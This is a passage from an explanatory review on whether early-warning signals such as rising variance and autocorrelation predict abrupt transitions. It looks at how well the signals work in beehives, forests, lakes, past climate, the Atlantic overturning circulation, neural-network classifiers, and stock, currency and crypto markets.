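The warning dates are more discouraging than the scores. Proverbio and colleagues chose the threshold for mean temperature that best balanced hits against false alarms, and noted when each hive first stayed beyond it for five days. With the 20-minute data, all ten hives crossed the threshold, on dates from 24 August to 23 October. With daily averages, all six survivors crossed it, but two of the four collapsing colonies never did. Because every surviving hive also triggered the alert, it gives a beekeeper little reason to treat one colony before another, though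 Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could still help.

Temperature was also a poor proxy for colony strength. In some hives the number of bees fell for weeks while the temperature stayed steady, and in others the temperature fell while the number of bees did not. The fluctuations already resembled red noise before the temperature dropped, which left little room for further reddening. Some jumps in variance and autocorrelation coincided with people handling the sensors.

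### Forests that died beside forests that survived

With satellite data, researchers can compare many more cases. *Complex Realities, Simple Signals?* (Knecht and colleagues, 2025) pairs forests around the world that died during droughts and heatwaves with nearby forests that survived. The greenness of the two forests in each pair had followed a similar course until the year of the die-off. The paired sites were 3.2 kilometres apart on average, so they had probably been through the same drought.

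None of the indicators reliably distinguished the forests that died. Autocorrelation rose significantly before only about 42 per cent of the die-offs. The length of record and the width of window that the analysts chose explained the trends better than any feature of the die-offs did. By contrast, *Reduced resilience as an early warning signal of forest mortality* (2019) reports that in California unusually high autocorrelation often appeared before the forest lost its greenness, and 6 to 19 months before trees died.

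A referee objected that droughts are sudden shocks, so the theory does not predict slowing before them. Knecht and colleagues answer in their *Reply to Reviewer 2* that both forests in a pair faced the same shock, so the one that died had presumably lost more resilience beforehand. They add in the *Response to Reviewer 1* that small droughts can leave lasting damage and so act as a slow pressure as well as a shock.

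This defence of the test is reasonable, but it assumes that the paired forests were otherwise alike. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for differences in species, roots or local climate. If one forest died because its roots were shallower, its recovery might not have been slowing beforehand. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using the indicators to predict die-offs than against the theory of critical slowing down.

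It also casts doubt on maps that use the same indicators to show where vegetation is losing resilience. Knecht and colleagues cite work that found less than 30 per cent agreement between the spatial patterns in different studies. According to Rocha and colleagues, the mapmakers have not assessed the maps' accuracy, and researchers have documented few of the stable cases needed to do so.

### Why the experiments did better

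Experimenters chose systems they expected to tip and increased a pressure they understood. Abrupt changes in the field have mixed causes, and the standard signals should precede only some of them. If one abrupt shift in three is a bifurcation, and a signal appears before 80 per cent of bifurcations but only 20 per cent of other shifts, it will precede 40 per cent of all shifts, however carefully the analyst treats the data.

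The experiments also had much better measurements, with either replicate cultures or daily samples and a reference lake. O'Brien and colleagues had monthly or yearly averages, and the bee researchers measured temperature instead of counting bees. The seasons also added trends, which detrending only partly removed.

Some of the poor results may reflect errors in the tests, since even a good indicator would score badly on lakes that O'Brien and colleagues labelled wrongly. But the errors would have to be large to account for scores this low. Suppose a quarter of the series labelled as transitions were not transitions, and a tenth of the other series were. An indicator with a true informedness of 0.6 would still score 0.39, well above the 0.22 of the best indicator in the table. A more plausible explanation, and one consistent with the theory, is that many genera showed little of the slowing,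 as can happen when several species interact. Even then, a manager would have to know in advance which genera to watch.

O'Brien and colleagues propose estimating stability from how species affect one another rather than looking specifically for critical transitions, since a loss of stability matters to managers whether or not a tipping point is near. Proverbio and colleagues recommend measuring colony strength directly and more often. They still see a use for cheap thermometers, because the temperature in a collapsed hive approaches that of the outside air, so a beekeeper can detect the loss remotely.

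## Climate records and trained classifiers

Ice cores and sediments go back much further than any monitoring programme, so researchers can use them to test the signals over much longer periods before a shift. But these records are indirect. Scientists infer past temperature from the share of heavy hydrogen in old ice, or past drought from dust on the sea floor, and one sample may average conditions over many years.

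### Eight ancient shifts

*Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) examined eight abrupt changes. The oldest was the end of the tropical "greenhouse" Earth about 34 million years ago, when ice caps formed. The most recent was North Africa's change from savanna to desert about 5,000 years ago. Four were the ends of ice ages, all recorded in a single Antarctic ice core. The researchers cut off each record before the shift and used the standard method to look for a trend in lag-1 autocorrelation.

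Autocorrelation rose before all eight shifts, with Kendall's tau between 0.17 and 0.83. Dakos and colleagues looked for equally strong trends in surrogate records. Chance was very unlikely to explain the trends before three of the shifts: the end of the greenhouse Earth, the end of the last ice age, and the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold period that interrupted the warming after that ice age. These three records were the most detailed. About half of the eight trends could have arisen by chance, including the North African one, which had a tau of 0.59 but came from a few data points almost a century apart.

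The researchers assessed the records together using Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over the records, where p is the probability of finding a trend that strong by chance. The combined probability was 0.003, so chance is a poor explanation for the set as a whole, but this doesn't mean every record contains a signal. For example, if three records had p = 0.01 and the other five had p = 0.5, the combined probability would still be about 0.005.

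All eight records led up to a known shift, so Dakos and colleagues could not count false alarms, and their study is open to the prosecutor's fallacy. They reduced that risk by leaving out points that, judged by eye, seemed to belong to the shift itself. They also found a comparable rise in autocorrelation in simulations from three climate models that crossed a known threshold. Slowing can therefore be visible in data of this kind, but the comparison cannot show what caused the rise in the ancient records.

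The researchers were cautious about forecasting. They warned that ice caps and ocean heat might show no detectable slowing over a century, because carbon dioxide is now rising quickly compared with their response. In its press release on the study, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2008) said that human influence is too fast to produce records long enough to judge the climate as a whole. Scheffer added, in *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008), that slowing makes it hard to say how close the tipping point is.

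### Sudden warmings in Greenland

During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly jumped from a cold state to a much warmer one, in what are known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Ditlevsen and Johnsen searched a Greenland ice core with unusually fine resolution for warnings before about 20 of these events. They found no significant rise in variance or autocorrelation before any of them, and concluded that the jumps were noise-induced.

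Their second reason for this conclusion was that the waiting times between jumps fitted an exponential distribution, which is typical of events that occur at random with a constant probability. If the average wait were 2,000 years, for example, the chance of a jump in the next century would be about 5 per cent, whether the last one had happened 100 or 3,000 years earlier. If pressure built up steadily after each jump, the next one should instead become more likely over time.

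The two studies overlap at the Bølling warming, near the end of the ice age. Dakos and colleagues had reported rising autocorrelation before it in another Greenland core. Lenton (2012), in *Climate bifurcation during the last deglaciation*, found no warning in the finer record. The two results barely conflict, because the earlier trend was weak and, like some of their others, could have arisen by chance.

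Ditlevsen and Johnsen wrote that their analysis excluded a bifurcation, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. The signal could also be missing because the climate approached a threshold too quickly, or because the chemistry of the ice only faintly reflected the variable that was slowing down. The exponentially distributed waiting times between events make noise the more likely explanation, but about 20 events are too few to rule out a modest change in the odds over time. The objection also does not extend to the ends of the ice ages, which Ditlevsen and Johnsen treated as a separate kind of transition, driven by changes in the Earth's orbit.

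### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The salt helps sustain the flow by making the northern water dense enough to sink. If rain and melting ice freshen that water, less of it sinks, the current brings less salt north, and the water becomes fresher still. In some models this feedback produces a fold, with fresh water as the control parameter.

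Instruments have measured the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation continuously only since 2004, which is too short a record for the standard method. Researchers therefore use sea-surface temperature and salinity, which have much longer records. *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2021) found significant early-warning signals in eight indices based on such data. Fang and colleagues describe an analysis of the northern Atlantic from 1900 to 2020 in which autocorrelation and variance both rose. This result would pass Ditlevsen and Johnsen's check, which requires the two to rise together.

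In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated a date for the collapse by fitting a model of an approaching fold to a temperature index and extrapolating it to the threshold. Their estimate was around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent interval from 2025 to 2095.

Small errors can greatly change the result of such an extrapolation. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate is proportional to the distance left, so this square falls linearly under steadily rising pressure. If it was 1 a century ago and is 0.5 now, it will reach zero in another 100 years. But if the present value could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the time left could be anywhere from 43 to 233 years. The calculation also assumes that the decline is linear and that the pressure will keep rising at the same pace.

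Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) rejected the predicted tipping date in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They objected to the assumptions behind the extrapolation, the use of one index to represent a whole ocean circulation, and the quality of the old measurements. Once they allowed for these uncertainties, the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. Boers co-wrote the paper, which shows that a researcher can accept the evidence of slowing and still reject the date.

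Old measurements are a problem because ships sampled the sea much more sparsely in the nineteenth century than they did later. Suppose a temperature index always has a variance of 1 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.7. In the early decades, half of the yearly values are missing at random, and the people who compile the record fill each gap with the long-term average. The early part then has a variance of 0.5 and an autocorrelation of 0.35, while the complete, later part has the true values, so both statistics double even though the ocean has not changed. Real gap-filling methods are more sophisticated, but they can also leave similar trends. In an earlier study from 2023, Ben-Yami and colleagues found that gap filling could create false signs of slowing, although the North Atlantic signal remained significant after they allowed for it.

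### Observations that disagree with 27 models

*No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations* (Boers, October 2026) tested for critical slowing down in climate-model simulations of 1850 to 2014. A new puzzle is that none of the 27 models showed it in the temperature index, where observations do. Most models also showed none in the strength of the circulation itself at two latitudes, although individual runs of some models did, even with a conservative test.

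The test found no slowing in any of the 27 models, and missed detections are unlikely to explain this. If all 27 were losing stability and the test caught only 20 per cent of such cases, the chance of finding none would be about 0.2 per cent. That figure assumes the models are independent, but many share code, so the true chance would be higher. The result is still good evidence that the simulated circulation is not losing stability.

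Boers sees the mismatch as a reason to worry about the real ocean. If something unrelated to the circulation, such as a change in North Atlantic weather, could make the temperature index appear to slow down, at least some of the models should reproduce the effect. None does, so the observed slowing probably reflects a change in the circulation, possibly a loss of stability that the models miss.

The mismatch could also mean that the circulation is stable, as in the models, and that the signal comes from something they leave out. That could be a physical process missing from all of them or a fault in the measurements, since nineteenth-century ocean temperature records are incomplete, unlike simulated ones. The argument by elimination can rule out only processes that the models contain.

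If changing coverage explains the signal, slowing should appear in the simulated temperatures after an analyst removes the values that ships would have missed and fills the gaps in the same way. The 2023 result, in which the signal survived an allowance for gaps, counts against this explanation but does not rule out a missing physical process. Some individual model runs also showed slowing in a circulation that was not losing stability overall. Researchers cannot check whether the same has happened in the Atlantic, because they have no second run of the real ocean to compare. A real change in the circulation seems somewhat more likely than an artefact, but the evidence does not support predicting a date for its collapse.

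### A false alarm about sea ice

An early-warning signal can be physically real even when there is no tipping point ahead. In *False alarms*, Wagner and Eisenman (2015) studied an idealised climate model in which sea ice disappears smoothly as the planet warms, with no bifurcation and no faster retreat towards the end. The autocorrelation of the summer ice area still increased as the ice shrank, although its variance fell.

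A change in heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm something by one degree, can produce this pattern. Let T be a small departure from the equilibrium temperature, c the heat capacity and λ the strength of the pull back to equilibrium:

c dT/dt = −λT + shocks.

The recovery rate is λ/c and the variance is σ²/(2λc), where λ is the strength of the pull back to equilibrium, c is the heat capacity, and σ is the strength of the shocks. Doubling c halves both the recovery rate and the variance. It also raises an autocorrelation of 0.37 to 0.61, because the system stores more heat and responds more slowly. The pull back to equilibrium is as strong as before.

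Ditlevsen and Johnsen's check would catch this false alarm, because the variance falls instead of rising. But Wagner and Eisenman showed that a similar mechanism can raise both statistics without a bifurcation. In the equation above, this happens if σ doubles along with c, since the variance then doubles too. An analyst who had only the temperatures could easily mistake the result for an approaching fold, and would need to know how the surface was changing, for example that open water was replacing ice, to recognise the error.

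### Networks trained on simulated bifurcations

Variance and autocorrelation reduce a whole record to one or two numbers. Much of what they leave out may also be informative, such as the lopsided fluctuations that develop near a fold or the rhythm that appears near a Hopf bifurcation. A neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from examples, can in principle use the whole record. But examples are hard to find because few systems have left good records of many transitions.

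Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) used simulations instead, in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*.

1. They generated random equations for two interacting variables and kept those with a stable equilibrium.
2. They added noise and slowly moved a parameter towards a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation. In other simulations they kept the parameter fixed.
3. They cut off each record before any transition, removed the slow trend, and labelled it with the type of bifurcation ahead or with "none".
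4. They trained the network on hundreds of thousands of these records, adjusting it until it gave high probabilities to the correct labels.

The network combined layers that detect short patterns with layers that carry information along the record. For each new record, it returned the probability of each of the four labels. Bury and colleagues tested it on 268 real and simulated records, from fields including climate and ecology, and found that it detected more transitions with fewer false alarms than variance or autocorrelation did.

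The approach relies on the similarity between systems near the same type of bifurcation, but a network trained this way has learned only what the simulations contain. In *Learning from the past*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024), including Bury, stress that the approach relies on the real system resembling some of the training examples and assumes that a bifurcation exists. If the training set has no examples of sparse ship measurements or growing heat capacity, for instance, the network has no basis for distinguishing their effects from slowing. The lake study by O'Brien and colleagues shows how badly training on simulations can work, since EWSNet, another network trained this way, did little better than guessing.

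Researchers can enlarge the set of training examples. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues, 2023) mentions a network that Huang and colleagues trained to estimate the probability of rate-induced tipping, which the standard indicators often miss. But researchers still have to think of each mechanism and simulate it realistically.

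Simulations cannot establish how often transitions occur in reality, so the network's probabilities will be too high if transitions are rarer than in its training set.

### Learning from a system's own past

Ma and colleagues replaced the simulations with records of the system's own earlier transitions. They split the time between two successive transitions in half, labelling the first half "neutral" and the second "pre-transition". They made thousands of surrogate records from each half, trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart, and applied the classifiers to later transitions. This method does not require any assumption about bifurcations.

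The historical test covered 12 periods leading up to a transition. Seven came from Mediterranean sediments that record sudden losses of oxygen, two from the ends of ice ages and three from building activity in Pueblo societies. Variance rose in nine of the 12 and autocorrelation in seven. The probability that the classifier assigned to a transition rose in all 12.

Tossing a coin for each case would give nine or more rises about 7 per cent of the time and seven or more about 39 per cent of the time. The standard indicators' results are therefore hard to distinguish from chance. The classifier's perfect score is more impressive, though the 12 cases are not independent, because some of the Mediterranean records describe the same event at different sites.

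Ma and colleagues also tested whether each method could distinguish the later halves from the earlier ones. They added a laboratory system of chick heart cell clusters whose beat changes from regular to alternating.

| System | Best method |
|---|---|
| Chick heart cells | Classifier and autocorrelation, equally |
| Mediterranean sediment, first core | Classifier |
| Mediterranean sediment, second core | Classifier |
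| Mediterranean sediment, third core | Autocorrelation |
| Antarctic ice core | Classifier |
| Pueblo building activity | Classifier |

These results are promising, but the "neutral" records are a weak substitute for records from stable systems. Each came from a system that later tipped, and the classifier only had to recognise the second half of the period before the transition. Any steady change between transitions could help it do so, including gradual changes in how the sediment formed, even if the change was unrelated to stability. A harder test would include long periods that were not followed by a transition.

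The thousands of surrogates also make the training data look more extensive than it is. They reproduce the statistics of a few past transitions, so they contain little information about how the next one might differ. If the next transition has a new cause, its approach may look nothing like the training records. Researchers have trained a detector on an online game, which can provide many more real transitions, but they cannot repeat the ice ages to collect more climate data. For an unprecedented shift, there are no earlier examples to train on.

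### Forecasting until the physics fails

Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (October 2026) publicised a method by Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues that needs no examples of transitions. They train a neural network on a system's behaviour before it tips, then use the network to forecast what the system will do next. The training data include nothing from after the tipping point, so the forecasts should go wrong once the system passes it.

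To detect the error in advance, the researchers check each forecast against a physical law that the system must obey, such as conservation of mass. If the forecast for a date breaks the law by more than a set amount, they predict that the system will tip on that date. They don't need to know all the equations that govern the system.

A test of the method used a simplified model of low clouds over the ocean. The model's cloud cover collapses when carbon dioxide gets high enough, and does not return at once when carbon dioxide falls. In an example forecast made almost two and a half years ahead, the network predicted the time of the collapse to within about ten days, using only conservation of mass. Variance and autocorrelation did poorly on the same model. Autocorrelation rose in none of its five variables, and variance rose only in cloud cover.

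However, all the tests used simulated systems, and the cloud model is much simpler than a real atmosphere. The model's carbon dioxide rose by about 10 per cent a year, far faster than in reality. The researchers also trained the network on 45 simulated histories from the same model, whereas the real climate has only one history.

To set the alarm threshold, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues measure how badly the forecasts break the law in ordinary conditions, using records kept apart from the training data. With n independent measurements, the observed distribution of these errors lies within

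ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, one would need about 740 measurements. That rate applies to each forecast, and the alarms accumulate. At 7 per cent per forecast, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent forecasts is 77 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms are hard to avoid over a long enough period unless the threshold is very strict.

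The check can also miss a transition, because a forecast can be wrong and still conserve mass. For example, a forecast that the clouds will stay as they are might conserve mass. The check may also give a false alarm, because a network's forecasts may fail to conserve mass when conditions are unfamiliar, even if no tipping point is near. In a test without a tipping point, two of the three types of network gave no false alarm at the strictest threshold. But the researchers had trained the networks on that same scenario, so the test does not show whether new but harmless conditions would cause false alarms.

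Rapid change reduced accuracy here too. In simulations of an aircraft wing tilting upwards until it lost lift, all three types of network predicted the loss accurately when the wing tilted at 1.32 degrees per unit of time. At 5 degrees, they tended to predict it later than it happened. A looser threshold corrected the timing but raised the rate of false alarms.

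## Records from stock, currency and crypto markets

Financial markets can change faster than ice sheets or ocean currents, but their records are much better. Daily share prices go back more than a century, and exchanges now record individual trades. An analyst can therefore test warning signals on quiet years as well as the years before crashes, and count the false alarms. A crash resembles a critical transition because prices fall abruptly and can take years to recover, but this does not show that the market loses stability beforehand.

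### The Dow Jones index over 115 years

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, studied the Dow Jones index, an average of the share prices of large American companies, before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. For each crash, they used about four years of daily closing values up to the index's peak, which came at least a month before the crash. They applied the standard method with windows of 500 trading days and measured the trend in each indicator over the last 250 days.

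Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but lag-1 autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. If recovery had slowed, slow fluctuations should also have grown more than fast ones, but both grew by similar amounts. Two other American indices and the main German and British indices showed no slowing either, and their variance generally rose. By Ditlevsen and Johnsen's check, this pattern suggests stronger shocks rather than a loss of stability.

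Guttal and colleagues then searched all 115 years for episodes in which Kendall's tau exceeded 0.9 for both variance and slow fluctuations. They found 16, matched nine of them to a major or minor crisis, and counted the other seven as false alarms.

| Signal | Matched crisis | Months from start of signal to crisis |
|---|---|---|
| August–November 1906 | Panic of 1907 | 7 |
| June 1926–May 1927 | 1929 crash | 40 |
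| February–October 1929 | 1929 crash | 8 |
| April 1937–February 1939 | 1937 recession | 5 |
| September 1973–March 1975 | 1973 oil shock | 2 |
| July 1983–June 1984 | 1983 crisis in Israel | 3 |
| November 1986–August 1988 | 1987 crash | 11 |
| December 1995–August 2000 | 2000 crash | 51 |
| February 2008–July 2009 | 2008 crash | 8 |

The false alarms came in 1916, 1946–47, 1951–52, 1954–57, 1959–61, 1966–68 and 1990–91. Guttal and colleagues say the signal before the 2000 crash lasted five years, but by their own dates it lasted a little over four. An investor who sold when it began would have missed the index more than doubling.

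Counting nine of the 16 warnings as correct is generous. The 1926–27 signal ended more than two years before the market crashed, and a crisis in Israel is doubtful evidence that a warning about Wall Street was correct. The table was also compiled by starting from the signals and looking for a crisis near each one, which makes matches easier to find. Counting only warnings of the four major crashes, and excluding the 1926–27 signal, leaves four correct warnings out of 16.

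Even so, the signals probably contain some information. They covered about 22 years, or 19 per cent of the record. Three of the four major crashes began during a signal, and the fourth came ten days after one ended. If the signals were unrelated to crashes, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance of at least three of the four beginning during one. Rising variance may therefore indicate a higher risk of a crash, but it is of little use for predicting when one will come.

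### Growing shocks or a growing index

To explain rising variance without slowing, Guttal and colleagues used the model

du = (−h + ru − u³) dt + σ dW,

where u stands for the level of the market, h is the control parameter, r is fixed at 3 and σ is the strength of the shocks. While h is between −2 and 2, the market has a high and a low stable state. If h rises slowly to 2, the high state disappears at a fold, and both variance and autocorrelation rise beforehand. In the alternative that Guttal and colleagues favour, h stays at 0, far from the fold, and σ grows.

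Growing shocks raise the variance but leave the recovery rate, and so the autocorrelation, unchanged. They also make a crash far more likely. If the shock size σ doubles from 0.5 to 1, the average time before the system falls to the low state drops from about 97 million time units to about 130 time units.

The shocks have to grow for this signal to appear. Guttal and colleagues also simulated a market of traders who imitate one another, in which crashes resemble those caused by strong but steady noise. Across 5,000 runs, none of the indicators showed a consistent trend before a crash. The model with growing shocks reproduces the pattern in the Dow, but it doesn't explain why the shocks grow or establish that the real market has two stable states.

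Rising variance without slowing may also result simply from growth in the index. Guttal and colleagues describe removing the trend from the closing values, but do not mention taking logarithms first. If an index doubles while its typical daily move stays at 1 per cent, that move doubles in points and its variance quadruples, while the autocorrelation stays the same. Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the values, so even moderate steady growth could produce a tau near 1 for variance. The same pattern would then appear in any long boom, whether or not a crash followed.

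Some of their other results fit this explanation. Volatility, which they measured as the variance of daily percentage changes, did not rise consistently before the 2000 crash in the Dow, or before the 1987 crash in the technology-heavy NASDAQ index. They also call the periods of the false alarms "bullish runs". *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the same four crashes were predictable, and lists accelerating growth with stable or falling volatility among the signs. Both this and the finding of rising variance can be true if prices rose and percentage changes did not get larger. The level of the index is unlikely to be the full explanation, because volatility did rise before some of the crashes.

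### Slowing before Black Monday

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, did take logarithms. They examined six series before four crises, using the last 200 and the last 500 trading days separately, with windows half as long as each period. Besides share indices, the series included two measures of financial stress before the 2008 crisis, the TED spread and the VIX. The TED spread is the gap between interest rates on loans between banks and on government bills, and the VIX reflects how much volatility investors expect.

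The table gives Kendall's tau for each series.

| Crisis and series | Autocorrelation, 200 days | Autocorrelation, 500 days | Standard deviation, 200 days | Standard deviation, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 | −0.57 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Asian crisis 1997, Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Dot-com crash 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 | −0.56 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| 2008 crisis, S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.56 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
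| 2008 crisis, TED spread | 0.49 | −0.38 | −0.86 | 0.33 |
| 2008 crisis, VIX | −0.60 | −0.51 | −0.74 | −0.39 |

All of these trends, including those in the wrong direction, were significant in a test that ignored the overlap between windows. Diks and colleagues therefore resampled the daily changes to build 1,000 artificial price records for comparison. The only rise in autocorrelation that remained significant was the one before Black Monday in the 200-day sample (p = 0.045). In the 500-day sample, autocorrelation fell before the same crash.

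This is weak evidence of slowing. The researchers ran 36 tests, including tests of a third indicator, mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence. About two of the 36 would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance alone, and two were. Diks and colleagues showed that the second, for mutual information in the TED spread, came from a change in the shape of the distribution.

The length of the window could explain much of the disagreement over 1987. Guttal and colleagues tried more than 1.25 million combinations of settings, but none had a window shorter than 375 days. Diks and colleagues found slowing with a 100-day window but not with a 250-day one. They had expected such trends to develop over a few months, which a two-year window would blur. But shorter windows give more erratic estimates, so the 100-day result could easily be due to chance.

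The two studies also end their 1987 records on different dates. Guttal and colleagues stopped at the peak on 25 August, while Diks and colleagues continued to 13 October, after prices had slipped. Those seven weeks make up about a third of the final 100-day window in the later record, and a sustained fall in prices can raise autocorrelation without critical slowing down.

A more basic difficulty for both studies is that a share price has no obvious equilibrium to return to. Its daily changes are nearly unpredictable, so it behaves much like a random walk, in which each shock is permanent. Subtracting a smooth curve from the price creates an apparent equilibrium. For a pure random walk, smoothing with the 10-day bandwidth that Diks and colleagues used leaves residuals with a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.80, and a 20-day bandwidth would leave about 0.90. Their measured values before Black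 Monday were between roughly 0.7 and 0.9, so the smoothing may account for most of the autocorrelation, and a real change in the market has to be detectable beyond that effect.

### Faster data and individual traders

Daily data might be too infrequent to show warning signals. Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, tested this with the exchange rates of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the Japanese yen. They sampled prices from more than 38 million transactions at intervals ranging from 15 seconds to six hours. Currencies boom and crash often, so the researchers could test many events instead of one.

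They counted a signal only if autocorrelation, variance and the share of slow fluctuations all rose significantly at the same time and ended at high values. They found such signals reliably only when the interval between prices was shorter than the transition. For instance, an hour-long fall covers 240 intervals of 15 seconds but only a sixth of a six-hour interval. This may explain some negative results in other studies, though probably not the one for the Dow, because Guttal and colleagues found a similar pattern in one-minute data before the 2000 and 2008 crashes.

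Wen and colleagues conclude that the signals give reliable information about coming large movements, but two features of their test weaken that conclusion. They judged significance against shuffled residuals, which have no autocorrelation, so indicators computed from them drift less by chance than indicators computed from a real exchange rate. They also required variance to be high at the end of the signal. Volatile periods in markets tend to last, so high variance makes a large movement soon afterwards more likely even if no tipping point is near.

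Prices may also not show what individual traders are doing. In *Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability*, Ito, Hasada and colleagues (2026) used order data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange for November 2019 to December 2020. They grouped the anonymous order-submitting servers into 186 market participants and measured how much each participant's trading fluctuated from minute to minute. They then chose the five days in 2020 when price volatility rose most from the day before.

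For each of the five days, the researchers picked the participants whose trading had become more variable before the other four days, then tested whether the same participants' trading gave a warning before the fifth. The indicator generally peaked before 8 January and 28 August. It rose sharply but only to a modest level before 25 February, and it fluctuated too widely to show a clear rise before 9 and 13 March, during the first Covid shock.

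The method is promising because it tests each day with participants chosen from other days, but it uses later days to predict earlier ones, which a real forecaster could not do. It also does not test for slowing. Ito and colleagues relied on the size of the fluctuations because the correlations between participants were too noisy. The January signal may have reflected traders preparing for 10 January, a scheduled settlement date for futures and options.

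### Recent tests with controls

Kang (2026), in *The Physics of Price Discovery*, looked for warnings of disruption caused by herding among individual investors in South Korea. Most of this herding was panic selling. The data covered about 2,200 stocks from January 2020 to February 2025. Kang computed the autocorrelation and variance of individual investors' net purchases over 20 days and combined them into a warning score. The score was meant to predict when the effect of institutional investors' trades on prices would switch from positive to negative.

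The score's AUC was 0.504 for switches within five days, 0.510 within ten and 0.560 within 20, little better than guessing. At the best threshold for the 20-day forecasts, 88 per cent of warnings were right and no switch was missed, but warning every day would do just as well if the switches were spread at random. With 163 switches in 1,259 trading days, about 94 per cent of 20-day periods would then contain at least one.

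*Systemic Risk Radar* (Neela, 2025) has a similar problem. The paper reports that its neural network, trained on correlations between shares, caught every loss in three crises. In two of them, the network's AUC was 0.41 and 0.25, worse than random guessing. In the third, the Covid crash, every case in the test period counted as a crisis, so no false alarm was possible.

Kang suggests that herding starts too suddenly for slowing to develop, because each burst of trading sets off more. In a model of this feedback, each surge triggered an estimated 1.09 further surges on average, enough to make the process explosive. But this estimate is very uncertain. A version restricted to values below one gave 0.998, which lies outside its own 95 per cent interval of 0.05 to 0.66. The study also used 20 daily observations per window, fewer than the 30 to 50 that Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend.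 It therefore provides stronger evidence that the indicators failed than it does for Kang's explanation.

A single crash can be misleading in crypto markets. Many traders buy bitcoin futures with borrowed money. If the price falls far enough, the exchange automatically closes their positions, and these forced sales push the price down further and trigger more forced sales. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) examined seven such cascades between 2022 and 2025. In the largest, on 10 October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions.

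For each cascade, Garcia Seuma tried 39 combinations of smoothing, window and record length and counted how many gave a significant rise in autocorrelation. In October 2025 the signal seemed to be in the borrowing and trading data, with 23 combinations showing a rise for open interest (the total value of outstanding contracts) and only four for the price. In the August 2024 cascade, three showed a rise for open interest and 28 for the price. Someone who studied only October 2025 would therefore have recommended watching open interest, even though it rarely gave the signal in August 2024.

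The price slowed in most combinations before five of the seven cascades and in almost none before the other two. Those two, in February and October 2025, followed sudden news about American tariffs. Garcia Seuma hypothesizes that pressure built up over hours or days before the other five, and proposes testing this on future cascades.

The evidence of slowing before the five events is also weaker than the counts suggest. In August 2024 the median tau for the price was 0.05. This barely perceptible rise passed as significant because the record contained many overlapping windows. Garcia Seuma did not check how often the price shows the same pattern in ordinary periods.

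Price variance rose before most cascades, but Garcia Seuma considers this uninformative because some measure of variance is nearly always rising in crypto markets. *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse* had described a rising standard deviation as an effective warning of crypto price collapses, while noting that its errors were hard to detect.

One indicator did pass a comparison with ordinary periods. The ratio of aggressive buying to aggressive selling became less variable before all six cascades for which there were data, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In four of the six, the drop in variability was larger than in 95 per cent of 300 ordinary periods. A trader who applied that threshold once a day would get about 18 false alarms a year and, with seven cascades in four years, only about 6 per cent of warnings would be right. Garcia Seuma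 also considers the indicator too weak to warn of individual cascades.

Methods are hard to compare when some give warnings much more readily than others, so Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, accepted a method only if it gave false alarms in 3 to 7 per cent of control periods. The market data consisted of two-hour segments of trading, with 38 from ordinary times and 16 from two crises, the volatility jump of February 2018 and the Covid crash of March 2020.

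None of the methods qualified. The table shows the results for the standard method that came closest, the better of the two more complex methods, and Mullett's method.

| Method | False alarms | Crisis segments caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 5 of 38 (13%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Permutation entropy (disorder in the sequence of values) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Mullett's method | 0 of 38 | 0 of 16 |

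The acceptance rule was stricter than it looks because there were only 38 control segments. A method had to raise exactly two false alarms to fall within the permitted range, since one is 2.6 per cent and three are 7.9 per cent. A method could therefore fail because its count jumped from one to three. Mullett found that autocorrelation would have qualified on one-hour segments if the range had been slightly wider.

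Autocorrelation and permutation entropy gave warnings more often in ordinary segments than in crises. At a looser setting, autocorrelation and Mullett's method each caught three crisis segments and gave nine false alarms, which is still worse than guessing. But the 16 crisis segments came from only two events, so they count as far fewer than 16 independent tests.

### Crashes that outrun a warning

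On 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official report quoted by TraderPlanet. This "flash crash" was not a regime shift, because the fall did not last, but it shows how little time automated trading can leave for a warning.

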